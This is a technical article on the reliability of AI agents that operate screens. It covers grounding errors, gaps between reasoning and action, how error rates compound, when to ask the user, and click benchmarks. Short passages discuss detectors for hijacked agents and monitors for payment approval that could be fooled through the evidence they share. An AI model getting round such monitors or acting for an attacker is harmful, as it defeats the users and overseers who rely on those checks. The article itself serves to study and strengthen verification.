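# Reliability of AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, and how their actions are verified

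## How an AI agent operates a screen

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its screen, mouse and keyboard, sometimes with code as well. The user types an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out through the same windows, menus and forms a person would use. Developers build such agents because many programs lack a complete API, an interface that accepts exact commands from other software. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), an overview of AI agents, notes that the screen gives access to old and proprietary programs but carries much less structure than an API call.

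These agents reached the public in October 2024, when Anthropic released computer use as a beta and warned that the model could misread screens and take wrong actions. OpenAI released a research preview of its Computer-Using Agent in January 2025. By August 2026, Anthropic had made computer use generally available to developers on its platform, along with a second tool that reads the structure of web pages, as it announced in *Build production agents with computer use*.

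An agent may understand an instruction and still fail to carry it out. Understanding here means that the model has written a correct account of what the instruction asks and what to do next. Several steps lie between that text and the intended result, and each can fail separately. The example for all of these steps is the instruction "send the March invoice to Anna Berg", which succeeds only if the invoice reaches her mail server.

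### The loop

The model never touches the computer. It produces text, and a separate program takes the screenshots, turns the model's requests into mouse and keyboard events, and returns the results. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's guide for developers, sets out the cycle. For the invoice it would run roughly like this:

1. The program sends the model the instruction and the list of actions it may request, such as click, type, scroll, wait or take a screenshot.
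2. The model requests a screenshot. The program returns an image of the screen, which shows a mail program with an inbox and a "New message" button.
3. The model writes some reasoning ("I need to open a new message first") and then a command: left click at (88, 140), counted in pixels from the top left corner.
4. The program performs the click and pauses, perhaps for half a second, so that the mail program can respond.
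5. The program returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats for the address, the attachment and the Send button.

Some agents receive an accessibility tree as well as the screenshot, or in place of it. The tree is the structured list of controls that an application exposes to screen readers. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test suite for computer-use agents, supports the image alone, the tree alone, or both.

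The loop normally ends when the model replies with a plain message ("I have sent the invoice") and no further command. The model therefore decides when the task is over, and the basic loop doesn't check the mailbox to confirm the message. The signals during the loop also give little evidence that an action worked. In Anthropic's guide, the program can respond to a click with the text "OK", which records only that the program issued the click. In OpenAI's developer interface, a computer call has the status "completed" once the model has finished generating it, before anything has happened on the machine.

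Models can also output several actions in one turn, such as clicking the address field, typing the name and taking a screenshot. This saves time, but the agent types "Anna Berg" before a screenshot shows whether the click worked. Anthropic tells developers to stop such a batch at the first failure. However, a click in the wrong place raises no error, so the typing goes ahead.

### What the screenshot leaves out

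*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) models an agent operating a computer as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formalism for acting on incomplete information. The state covers everything in the computer, but the agent gets only an observation, such as a screenshot. The current state and the agent's action determine a probability distribution over next states, so the same click in the same state may have different results.

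In the invoice task, the hidden part of the state includes the contents of the PDF, the network connection, and any half-written message to Anna Berg in another window. Small visible text, such as file names in a sidebar, may also be illegible to the agent because developers often shrink screenshots to fit the model's image limits. Anthropic provides a zoom action for this reason. An agent that doesn't use it could easily mistake last year's March invoice for this year's.

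The screen can also change between the agent's screenshot and its action. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed this interval on ten desktop tasks, run on one virtual machine with the model Claude Opus 4.6, and found an average of 6.51 seconds and a range of 3.18 to 13.23. The sample is small and faster models would shorten the wait, but a notification can appear in a fraction of a second. *NaturalGAIA* (2025) describes the same problem on phones, where a pop-up can change the screen before the agent carries out a precise action chosen for the earlier one.

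Not every change does harm, and Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give an exact condition for the ones that do. Let *s*<sub>c</sub> be the state of the page when the agent looks, *s*<sub>u</sub> the state when its action *a* arrives, and Bind(*a*, *s*) the element or value that the action refers to in state *s*. The action goes astray when

*s*<sub>c</sub> ≠ *s*<sub>u</sub> and Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>c</sub>) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>u</sub>).

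A clock ticking over in the corner changes the screen without affecting what a click does. But on the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement loads late, covers part of the article and takes the click meant for the text beneath it. A change can also matter when nothing moves, such as when a price refreshes beside a button. People notice such changes and hold back, but an agent that is still generating its answer does not. Browsers give outside programs no standard way to freeze a page while the agent finishes.

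### Five points of failure

The agent first has to understand the request, which can be ambiguous. "The March invoice" might mean the invoice dated March or the one for work done in March, and the address book may hold two people called Anna Berg.

The agent then chooses its next step. It may press Send before attaching the file, or misjudge the current state of the interface. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how such agents fail, lists cases in which the model mistakes a closed dialog for an open one or assumes that a failed action succeeded. It also describes operations that are hidden until another click reveals them, such as an "Attach file" command inside a mail program's menu.

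The agent then has to turn a description such as "the Send button" into a place to click, which researchers call grounding. The model causes some grounding errors, for example when two similar buttons are side by side, and the surrounding program causes others. Anthropic's sample code shrinks a display of 1512 by 982 pixels to about 88 percent before the model receives the image. If the model correctly places Send at (880, 440) in that image, the button is at (1000, 500) on the real display. A program that doesn't convert the coordinates clicks 120 pixels too far left and 60 too high, and may well hit a different button.

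The fourth point is delivery of the input to the right window. A typing command doesn't specify a destination, so the text goes to whatever control has the keyboard focus. If a calendar reminder has just taken the focus, "Anna Berg" ends up in the reminder. Similarly, a click at the right coordinates goes to the wrong window if another window now covers them.

The effect on the application comes last. The mail program may receive the click on Send but leave the message in the outbox because the connection has dropped, or reject an attachment that is too large. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points to a strict standard in AndroidWorld, a set of test tasks on Android phones. A messaging task there counts as done only when the phone's SMS database contains the intended message.

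Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) argue in *TACTILE* that clicking from screenshots merges choosing a target, performing the physical action and checking its result into one operation. When the step fails, the cause could be an old view of the screen, the wrong target, a coordinate error, misplaced focus or an application that did not respond. These causes are hard to distinguish using only the next screenshot.

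### Correct reasoning, wrong action

The reasoning an agent writes before an action reads the same whether the action succeeds or fails. For example, an agent may correctly write, "The address is right and the PDF is attached. I will click Send." The click may still land on Discard, a reminder may pop up and intercept it, or the message may get stuck in the outbox.

The mismatch can arise inside the model, before any input reaches the machine. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, describe a phone agent that wrote that it would tap a visible "+" button and then issued a command to launch an app. On another screen it announced a downward swipe and swiped up. They call this an execution gap. Its origin lies in how the model produces a response, with the reasoning *z* first and the action *a* after it, given the input *x*:

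π(*z*, *a* | *x*) = π(*z* | *x*) · π(*a* | *x*, *z*).

A model's reasoning makes some actions more likely but does not determine which one it takes. Cai and colleagues showed this with 23 phone screens on which a model had stated a valid plan and then wrongly launched an app. When they gave the model the same reasoning again and asked only for the action, it matched the reference action on 13 of the 23. A version trained to correct such actions matched on all 23, so training can at least partly fix the failure. The team chose these screens because the model had failed on them, so the results can't be used to estimate how common the failure is.

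In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scored each step of several phone agents on whether the reasoning implied the correct action and whether the agent issued the correct action. The reasoning was right more often than the action in 14 of 18 pairings of model and dataset. In the other four, agents more often acted correctly after reasoning that implied a wrong action than the reverse. Written reasoning is therefore an unreliable guide to the action, whether the reasoning is right or wrong. Dong and colleagues worry most about over-trust, where a user approves a harmful action because the explanation sounds plausible.

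These comparisons use recorded screens, so they miss failures that occur only on a live system. For example, another window can take the focus and receive the agent's input, or a mail server can reject the agent's message. Such failures are in addition to any found on the recordings.

### Pixels, accessibility trees and code

How much the agent can know about a control before using it depends on how it acts.

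An agent that clicks by pixel works only from a screenshot, which lets it work on anything with a screen. Liu and colleagues note, for example, that a screenshot can show the word "Send", but usually not whether the word belongs to an enabled button or which control will receive the focus. The agent has to interpret hints such as a grey label, a blinking text cursor or a highlighted row, and applications draw these differently.

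The accessibility tree can explicitly record the state of a control, such as whether an item is selected or a menu is expanded. Microsoft's *UI Automation Properties Overview* includes properties for whether a Windows control is enabled, whether it has the keyboard focus and whether it can take it. The agent can often act through the tree too. On a Mac, it can invoke a button's press action without using coordinates. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the model receives a list of links, text boxes and buttons, each with a reference, and uses the reference to click. The model therefore doesn't have to find the element's pixel coordinates, though it can still pick the wrong reference.

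Liu and colleagues warn that real applications often expose trees that are incomplete, out of date or misleading. Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse*, part of the manual for a widely used browser automation library, recommends references for most web applications and the mouse for maps, drawing surfaces and custom controls without accessibility data. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of agent speed, found that trees are slow to generate in programs with many elements, such as the LibreOffice suite. Trees can also add thousands of tokens (the units of text a model processes) to every step.

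The third way is for the model to write a short script, which the program then runs. OpenAI recommends this for its GPT-6 Astra model. The information a script can provide depends on the library it uses. A script that moves the mouse and presses keys with PyAutoGUI provides no more information about the Send button than the screenshot does, but one that uses Playwright can query the page to check whether the button is enabled, which field has the focus or which boxes are ticked. In one of OpenAI's examples, the program queries the page to check whether a panel is open before it reports success. The drawback is that a single script can contain many actions and loops, so it might send forty invoices before the model receives another screenshot.

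All this concerns the control before the click. An enabled, focused Send button is no evidence that Anna Berg has the invoice.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

A failure matters more when it is hard to undo. An action is reversible if the user or the agent can easily restore the earlier situation, as after opening a menu, typing in a draft, renaming a file or moving a photo to the trash. Irreversible actions, such as making a payment, sending a message or permanently deleting a file, cannot be undone, or only with great difficulty or expense.

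Whether an action can be undone depends on the application and on timing. Moving a file to the trash is reversible until someone empties the trash. Some mail programs hold a message for a few seconds after the click on Send so that the user can call it back. Clearing sensitive information from a form may not undo the disclosure, because a web page can send what a visitor types before anyone presses Submit. For this reason, OpenAI's guide counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it.

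In the invoice task, nearly every step is reversible. If the agent attaches the February invoice or puts the name in the subject line, the agent or the user can still correct the draft. Clicking "Send" is the exception, and the agent can do it by accident. "Save draft" may be right beside "Send", and a click meant for "Save draft" that lands on "Send" sends the message.

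## What small error rates imply for long tasks and irreversible actions

Whether an agent that gets 99 of every 100 actions right is reliable enough depends on how many actions the task takes and how much harm a single wrong action can do.

### How errors add up

Suppose each action succeeds with probability *p*, however the earlier ones went, and a single wrong action spoils the task. The chance of completing *n* actions is then

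P(success) = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long computer tasks such as filing an expense claim, gives a sense of *n*. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the first version of the test. For tasks of these two lengths, the formula gives:

| Success per action | Over 30 actions | Over 318 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 55% | 0.2% |
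| 99% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% |

If each action succeeds 99% of the time, the agent completes about three in four of the short tasks and one in twenty-five of the long ones. To complete 90% of the long ones, it would have to make no more than one error in about 3,000 actions.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for task length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The longest task that an agent completes with probability *s* has about ln *s* / ln *p* actions, where *p* is the probability that each action succeeds. For an even chance of completing the task, that is 69 actions when *p* is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. An improvement that looks tiny on a single-step test can therefore let an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same probability.

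Repairing errors helps as much as avoiding them. If an agent errs on 1% of its actions but catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of its actions leave an unrepaired error, and its chance of completing 318 actions without one rises from 4% to about 73%. This assumes that the agent notices the errors it catches immediately, and that its repairs work and do no new damage. Current agents make little effort to repair errors. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, they used under 7% of their budget to find and fix their own mistakes.

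Trying to repair an error can also make things worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a test called UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost acknowledgment duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In the invoice task, if the connection drops just after the mail server accepts the message, an agent that sees no "Sent" notice and tries again sends Anna Berg the invoice twice.

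### Why the formula is only a baseline

Actions are not independent, and the dependence can push the result either way.

Some tasks are harder than others, so failures cluster, as the repeated runs by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues show. Clustering raises the average completion rate. If an agent gets 99.9% of actions right in half of its tasks and 98.1% in the other half, its overall accuracy is 99%. Over 318 actions, it completes 73% of the first group and almost none of the second, or about 36% in all, compared with the 4% that the simple formula predicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a similar split in practice, where runs tend to go well or go badly off course and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

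An error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the history, the less accurate the models' later answers were. Versions trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. The effect does not change *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, which already counts a run as failed at its first error. It matters for recovery, because a susceptible agent becomes less accurate when it has a mistake to repair.

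Wang, Wen and colleagues add recovery to the calculation. In their model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error that the agent can still repair, or lost. For illustration, they assume that each step carries a 3% chance of an error and a 5% chance that an existing error becomes fatal. An agent that never recovers survives 100 steps about 10% of the time. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, that rises to about 60%.

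The count of 318 is also rough, because a tool call may only take a screenshot, and some calls repair earlier mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

Long tasks can still succeed. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) achieved the result in its title by splitting the work into the smallest possible steps, with checks and votes on each one. This works when a wrong answer can be voted down before it has any effect, but a vote can't undo a click on Send after the message has gone.

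### When to ask the user

Before an irreversible action, the agent can stop and ask. Let *e* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes through, *c* the chance that the user catches the error when asked, and *k* the cost of asking. Going ahead has an expected loss of *eL*. Asking costs *k* and still lets through the errors that the user misses, for a total of *k* + *e*(1 − *c*)*L*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

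*e* × *L* × *c* > *k*.

For a $500 payment with a 2% chance of error and a user who catches 80% of errors, the left side is 2% × $500 × 80% = $8. Checking a payee and an amount takes perhaps twenty seconds, so the agent should ask. If the user approves almost everything and catches only one error in ten, asking is worth only $1. The rule leaves out the chance that the user blocks a correct payment, and it treats $500 as the same loss for everyone.

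The idea is older than these agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derived two probability thresholds for LookOut, a program that offered to schedule meetings mentioned in e-mails. LookOut did nothing if the probability that the user wanted a meeting was below the first threshold, asked if it was between the two, and acted if it was above the second. The more harm an unwanted action would do, the higher the second threshold. LookOut's uncertainty was about what the user wanted. For a computer-use agent, *e* must also include clicks that miss, screens that have changed and servers that reject the message, because an agent that counted only uncertainty about the instruction would almost never ask.

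Asking the user is also more disruptive in some situations than in others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) counts the interruption, the time to answer and the delay separately. When one person oversees several agents, each question holds up the others, and the paper proves that no rule that scores each agent separately always puts the questions in the best order. It also finds that an agent with other work to do can gain by asking early. For example, the agent might ask which Anna Berg the user means and look for the PDF while it waits.

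If the user can undo the action, *L* shrinks to the cost of undoing it. If reversing the payment takes $5 worth of time, asking is worth 2% × $5 × 80% = 8 cents, and the agent should usually proceed. But somebody has to notice the error in time. If there is a 10% chance that nobody does, the expected loss per error is 90% × $5 + 10% × $500 = $54.50, and asking is worth 87 cents. Most of that comes from errors that go unnoticed, so an undo button is much less useful without a way to detect errors.

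*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a simpler rule, under which an agent always gets approval before deleting, sending or buying, and generally doesn't for reversible actions. This is a sensible default and needs no estimate of *e*, but it leads to too many approval requests for small things. For a $3 purchase, with the same 2% and 80%, asking is worth about 5 cents.

### Most alarms are false

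A verifier could reduce the number of questions by flagging only suspicious actions. Suppose it is right 95% of the time, on good and bad actions alike, and that 2% of actions are wrong. Out of 10,000 actions:

- 200 are wrong, and the verifier flags 190 of them.
- 9,800 are right, and it flags 490 of those by mistake.

Only 190 of the 680 alarms, or 28%, are real. In general, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out, the share of real alarms is

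*e* × TPR / (*e* × TPR + (1 − *e*) × FPR),

where TPR is the share of wrong actions that the verifier flags and FPR the share of right ones. For half of the alarms to be real, it could flag no more than about 1.9% of the good actions. In a task of 318 actions, the original verifier would raise about 22 alarms, some 16 of them false, and people who see many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

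*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over. This is a different problem from misplaced clicks, but the arithmetic is the same. One detector gave an attacked run a higher score than a normal run about 88% of the time, yet when 2% of runs were attacked, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

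Testing a failure detector mostly on failed runs can make false alarms look rarer than they would be in actual use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97% to 99% of a detector's flags were correct, but 87% of the runs in the test had failed. The paper concludes that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

The verifier is still useful. Of the 9,320 actions it lets through, only 10 are wrong, which lowers the error rate among them from 2% to about 0.1%. Under the rule for asking, a question about the $500 payment is worth about $112 after an alarm and about 43 cents without one. Even though 72% of alarms are false, an alarm is well worth the user's attention when the loss is large and irreversible. For an action that costs $5 to undo, a question after the same alarm is worth only $1.12.

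### Verifiers that share the agent's blind spots

The calculation assumed that the verifier catches 95% of the errors this agent actually makes. Developers may have measured that figure on other errors, such as ones they planted for the test. Wang, Wen and colleagues give the relevant formula. If *M*<sub>1</sub> is a miss by the first check and *M*<sub>2</sub> a miss by the second, an error gets past both with probability

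P(*M*<sub>1</sub>) × P(*M*<sub>2</sub> | *M*<sub>1</sub>).

A second check can miss a far larger share of the errors that got past the first check than of errors overall. The same applies to an agent and its verifier. If the agent errs on 2% of actions and the verifier misses 5% of those errors, 1 action in 1,000 is wrong and undetected. If the verifier misses 60% of them because it misreads the same small text as the agent, 12 actions in 1,000 are wrong and undetected.

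Adding more judges does little to fix this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge 1,000 items and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that *m* equally correlated judges are worth is

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation).

The nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

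Using a different model to check an agent's actions helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between models that are individually more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automatic judge were wrong in the same cases, even across vendors. These studies used text, so they don't give a rate of shared errors for judging clicks. A verifier that sees only the agent's screenshot is further limited because neither it nor the agent can see facts missing from the image.

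A second check helps more when it uses different evidence. After an agent clicks Send, a second model looking at the same screen may also mistake a closed window for a sent message, whereas a query to the mail server can show that the message is still in the outbox. In a study of payment approval that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite, every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source of evidence that the monitors shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

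### Why understanding is not enough

The case against letting an agent take a sensitive action merely because it has understood the instruction runs as follows:

1. An agent can understand an instruction correctly while its action, or the effect of that action, is wrong.
2. Understanding therefore doesn't establish how likely the right effect is.
3. An agent should act without a further check only if the expected loss that the check would prevent is smaller than its cost.
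4. For payments, messages and permanent deletions the loss can be large, and a check afterwards may come too late to prevent it.
5. So before such an action, somebody needs evidence about the action itself: a measured error rate low enough for the stakes, or a check of this particular case.

The first premise is well supported. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use commercial agents, and the most frequent error was that an agent did something different from what it described. One agent's log read "click July 4th" while the screen showed July 9th selected. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, the models had the full plan and all the facts, and nearly all were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model tested fell below 50% within 15 turns. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026),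 a review of agent failures, found that agents that get most individual tool calls right often fail the whole task.

The third premise is more open to dispute, since it requires putting a price on errors, and some losses, such as a breach of privacy, are hard to price. The conclusion is also limited, since it permits an agent to pay bills alone if its record on such payments is good enough.

Models are improving fast. In 2025 GPT-5 could already carry out more than 2,100 steps of the running-total task in one go. Better models raise the payment size at which asking is worthwhile, but larger payments still warrant a question. If asking costs 50 cents, a question about the $500 payment stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below one in 800. For a $50,000 payment, the rate would have to fall below one in 80,000. Demonstrating even the first rate with 95% confidence takes about 2,400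 comparable payments without an error. Agents may well become reliable enough for small payments soon, and they should then stop asking about them.

People also make mistakes, so it would be unreasonable to hold an agent to a standard that no clerk meets. If the agent errs less often than the clerk, that is a good reason to give it the job, but the check should stay. The rule for asking applies to both, and many companies already require a second signature on large payments. Human fallibility also lowers *c*. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects. An agent's errors can also spread beyond the single office that a clerk's bad habit affects, because a flaw in a widely used model can affect every user at once.

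The rule already includes the time a check takes, as *k*, and sometimes that time is reason enough to skip the check. But checks can also save time. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 48 people supervised simulated agents, either checking only at the end or also at points chosen to minimise the expected total time. The extra checks cut the average time per task by 13.54%, because people found errors sooner and the agent had less to redo. They saved about 29% when the error came early but added 4.5% to the time when it came late. Every run in the comparison contained an error, so the saving would shrink as agents improve. The check points were also chosen only to save time, and Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

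## Tests of single clicks

The rule for asking needs an error rate, *e*, and the simplest way to measure part of it is to test one click at a time. In a grounding test, the model receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "click the Send button", and it answers with a single point. A script compares that point with a box that somebody has drawn around the correct control. If the box has its top left corner at (*x*, *y*), width *w* and height *h*, a click at (*u*, *v*) is correct when

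*x* ≤ *u* ≤ *x* + *w* and *y* ≤ *v* ≤ *y* + *h*.

The score is the percentage of clicks that fall inside their target boxes. If the target is the Send button, a click on the blank space next to it counts as a miss, the same as a click on Discard.

These tests use a fixed screenshot and never carry out the click, so a reminder can't take the focus and a server can't reject the message. The instruction names the action, so the model doesn't have to plan. Unless the box marking the target is wrong, a miss is the model's error, which makes these tests the clearest evidence on grounding. But they cover only a small part of a task. An agent that hits every button can still press Send before attaching the invoice, or click after the screen has changed.

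### ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro

ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected edition of an earlier test, has 1,272 instructions for screenshots of phones, desktops and websites. Its makers relabelled 11.3% of the items to fix wrong boxes and ambiguous instructions, according to *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Good models now click the right target on nearly every item. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 97.5% for a 27-billion-parameter model.

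At that level, a small difference in score is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Yuan and colleagues collected 58 published comparisons between a new model and the strongest earlier model of its size, and the median gap was 1.15 percentage points. Retraining one of their own small models from a different random seed changed its score by up to 2.6 points.

*ScreenSpot-Pro*, by Li, Meng and colleagues, is a harder test that uses professional software on high-resolution displays, where the controls are small and close together. EvalScope's guide to running it, also titled *ScreenSpot-Pro*, lists 1,581 instructions for 26 applications, from Word and Excel to MATLAB and the engineering program SolidWorks.

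Scores on this test have risen fast. *BiGrounder* (2026) lists 0.8% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and 72.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, released in 2025. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 92.7% for the new model without tools, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.3% for Claude Fable 5. The Fable figure comes from Mythos, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

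Much of the difficulty is in seeing small things, so zooming in helps. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rises from 76.6% to 81.5% when it can enlarge part of the image. In *GUI-Lens* (2026), a model proposes a region, checks it and then picks the point inside the crop. *MHVF* (2026) lists 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with this method. Each stage requires a separate call to the model, which makes the agent slower.

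A score of 92.7% still means about one miss in fourteen clicks. At that rate, the formula *p*<sup>*n*</sup> would give a 10% chance of 30 correct clicks in a row, but the formula should use the success rate on ordinary clicks, many of which go to large, labelled buttons that are easier to hit than a tool icon in SolidWorks. The score could also be too high, because the test shows each screen in only one version, with one wording of the instruction.

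### Changing the wording and the page

Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, varied both. They took 390 steps from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks with saved pages, and rendered each page in four versions:

- the original;
- a restyled page, with a different look and the buttons in a different order;
- the page at 70% browser zoom;
- the page with smaller text.

The researchers wrote two instructions for each version. A direct instruction names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". A relational instruction describes the target's position relative to a nearby element, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". The researchers reviewed every step by hand and kept only those where the box was correct and the instruction was unambiguous in all four versions.

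The tests covered three models with 7 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the base model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is the same model after further training on interfaces, and GTA1-7B adds reinforcement learning that rewards correct clicks. The results below are averages over runs with and without written reasoning, except for the published ScreenSpot-v2 scores.

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | Direct | Relational | Relational at 70% zoom |
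|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.8% | 86.9% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 89.7% | 91.0% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 92.4% | 92.8% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

Accuracy fell by 27 to 56 percentage points when instructions described a target by its relation to another element. UI-TARS hits nine in ten targets on ScreenSpot-v2, but only about one in three when it has to find a control by its neighbour. Real work often requires finding controls this way. For example, a list of forty invoices may have forty identical "Send" buttons, and the agent has to click the one beside Anna Berg's name.

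Training explains part of the pattern. After further training, UI-TARS did better than its base model on direct instructions but 10 points worse on relational ones. GTA1's reinforcement learning more than reversed that loss. Wang, Sikka and colleagues also fine-tuned UI-TARS on up to 25,000 altered pages, which made it slightly worse. Their method adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters, so training more of them might still work.

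At 70% zoom, scores fell by 3 to 8 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons. The researchers conclude that the models have partly memorised where things usually are, because some clicks landed where the target had been at full size. The smaller targets probably also contributed to the drop, since a control at 70% zoom covers only 49% of its original area.

Restyling the page barely changed the average scores, but it changed the result of 698 of 4,680 predictions: 378 hits became misses, and 320 misses became hits. An agent that found the Send button before a redesign may therefore miss it afterward, even if its overall accuracy on the site is the same.

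### Naming the right target and missing it

In some of the failures that Wang, Sikka and colleagues reproduce, the model identifies the right control in its written reasoning but clicks somewhere else.

When told to click "Notifications", the model correctly wrote that the option was in the left sidebar, between "Privacy and data" and "Security and logins", but the coordinates in the same answer did not match this description. When told to click the link to the left of "Side effects", the model correctly identified it as "Interactions" but then clicked a link on the right.

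These cases isolate the gap between understanding and action, because the correct description and the wrong point came from a single response to a still image. A user who checked only the reasoning would have found no error.

In other failures, reading the model's written reasoning would help catch the mistake. Asked to click on "Egypt", a model wrote that it needed the dropdown button to the right of the word. Asked to click an image labelled "Verizon", a model wrote that the image was at the bottom of the product details and then clicked an unrelated picture at the bottom of the screen. The paper gives examples of each kind of failure but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show what share of misses a careful reader would catch.

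Some of the collapse in accuracy on relational instructions comes from misunderstanding the instruction, as when a model confuses left and right, and some comes from models that describe the correct link but click another. Writing out the reasoning first reduced UI-TARS's loss on relational wording from 63.3 points to 48.7, so at least some of that loss came from difficulty working out which control the instruction meant. Writing out the reasoning made GTA1 less accurate in every condition, possibly because its training rewarded bare coordinates.

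### Where the wrong clicks land

A click that misses the Send button may land on an empty margin or on the Discard button. *CONCLICK* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each happens, using 161,640 predictions by 10 open models on five datasets, including ScreenSpot-Pro. A separate program marked the elements on each screenshot, and the researchers checked whether each wrong click fell on one of them.

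Depending on the dataset, about 74% to 88% of the wrong clicks hit another element, and the rest hit the background. Random clicks would have hit an element only about 23% to 39% of the time, so crowded screens don't explain this. Most of the wrong clicks were not near misses. The largest group hit an element outside a zone three times the target's width and height, which suggests that the model had picked a different control.

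The score counts a wrong click as one miss, whatever its consequences. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that should click "Review details" on an invoice but clicks "Pay now". That click may start a payment, which a later correct click won't necessarily reverse. If the agent clicks the background instead, the screen usually stays the same, so it can look again and retry.

The danger is probably smaller than the figures of 74% to 88% suggest, because the program that marked the elements also marked text, and a click on plain text often does nothing. Nobody executed these clicks, so the figures show only where they landed. Two checks found the labels fairly reliable. Two people reviewed 100 of the clicks that the program had classed as off target and agreed with 92 of the labels. Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed 500 of the wrong-element cases and judged that in 94% of them, only the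 annotated target fitted the instruction.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer clicks on wrong elements. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Libra-8B was more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5-7B, at 54.8% against 49.7%, yet it hit a wrong element in 38.2% of all its predictions, compared with 33.0%. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B to prefer the target over the elements that models tend to confuse with it, and then added a step that compares clicks from several enlarged crops. The results on ScreenSpot-Pro, with the last column obtained by subtraction, were:

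| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Correct | Other element | Background or unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.7% | 33.8% | 11.5% |
| After training | 66.0% | 30.3% | 3.7% |
| With crops as well | 72.4% | 25.9% | 1.8% |

Background clicks nearly disappeared, but wrong-element clicks fell by only a quarter. In the final version, 94% of the misses hit another element. If better models improve in the same way, they will miss less often, but a larger share of their misses will have an effect. Zhang and colleagues broke down the wrong clicks only for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether this holds for a model like GPT-6 Astra.

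Different models tend to click the same wrong element. In 55% to 79% of the examples that at least two models got wrong, two or more chose the same wrong element. In 13% to 28% of the examples that at least five got wrong, five or more chose the same one. Models' errors are therefore correlated in clicks as well as in judgments about text. A developer who has a second model locate the button, and accepts the click if the two agree, will sometimes accept a click on the wrong button.

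### Judging a click by its effect

A click outside the target box can still do what the user wanted. On many websites, a product's picture and title open the same page, and clicking a checkbox's label ticks the checkbox. If the target box surrounds only the product's title, a click on the picture counts as a miss even though it opens the right page.

Yuan and colleagues therefore performed the clicks and compared the results. Let *o*(*s*, *p*) be the outcome of clicking point *p* when the page is in state *s*, and *o*<sub>b</sub> the most common outcome of clicks inside the box, leaving out those that do nothing. A click is correct when

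*o*(*s*, *p*) = *o*<sub>b</sub>,

wherever *p* lies. This credits a click on the picture, and it rejects a click on a dead area inside the box.

The program moves the pointer to a spot, records the page, clicks, waits for the page to settle and records it again. It then logs whether the click opened a page or a window, sent data to the server, brought up a dialog, changed something visible or did nothing. It blocks new pages and any data being sent to the server, so every click starts from the same state.

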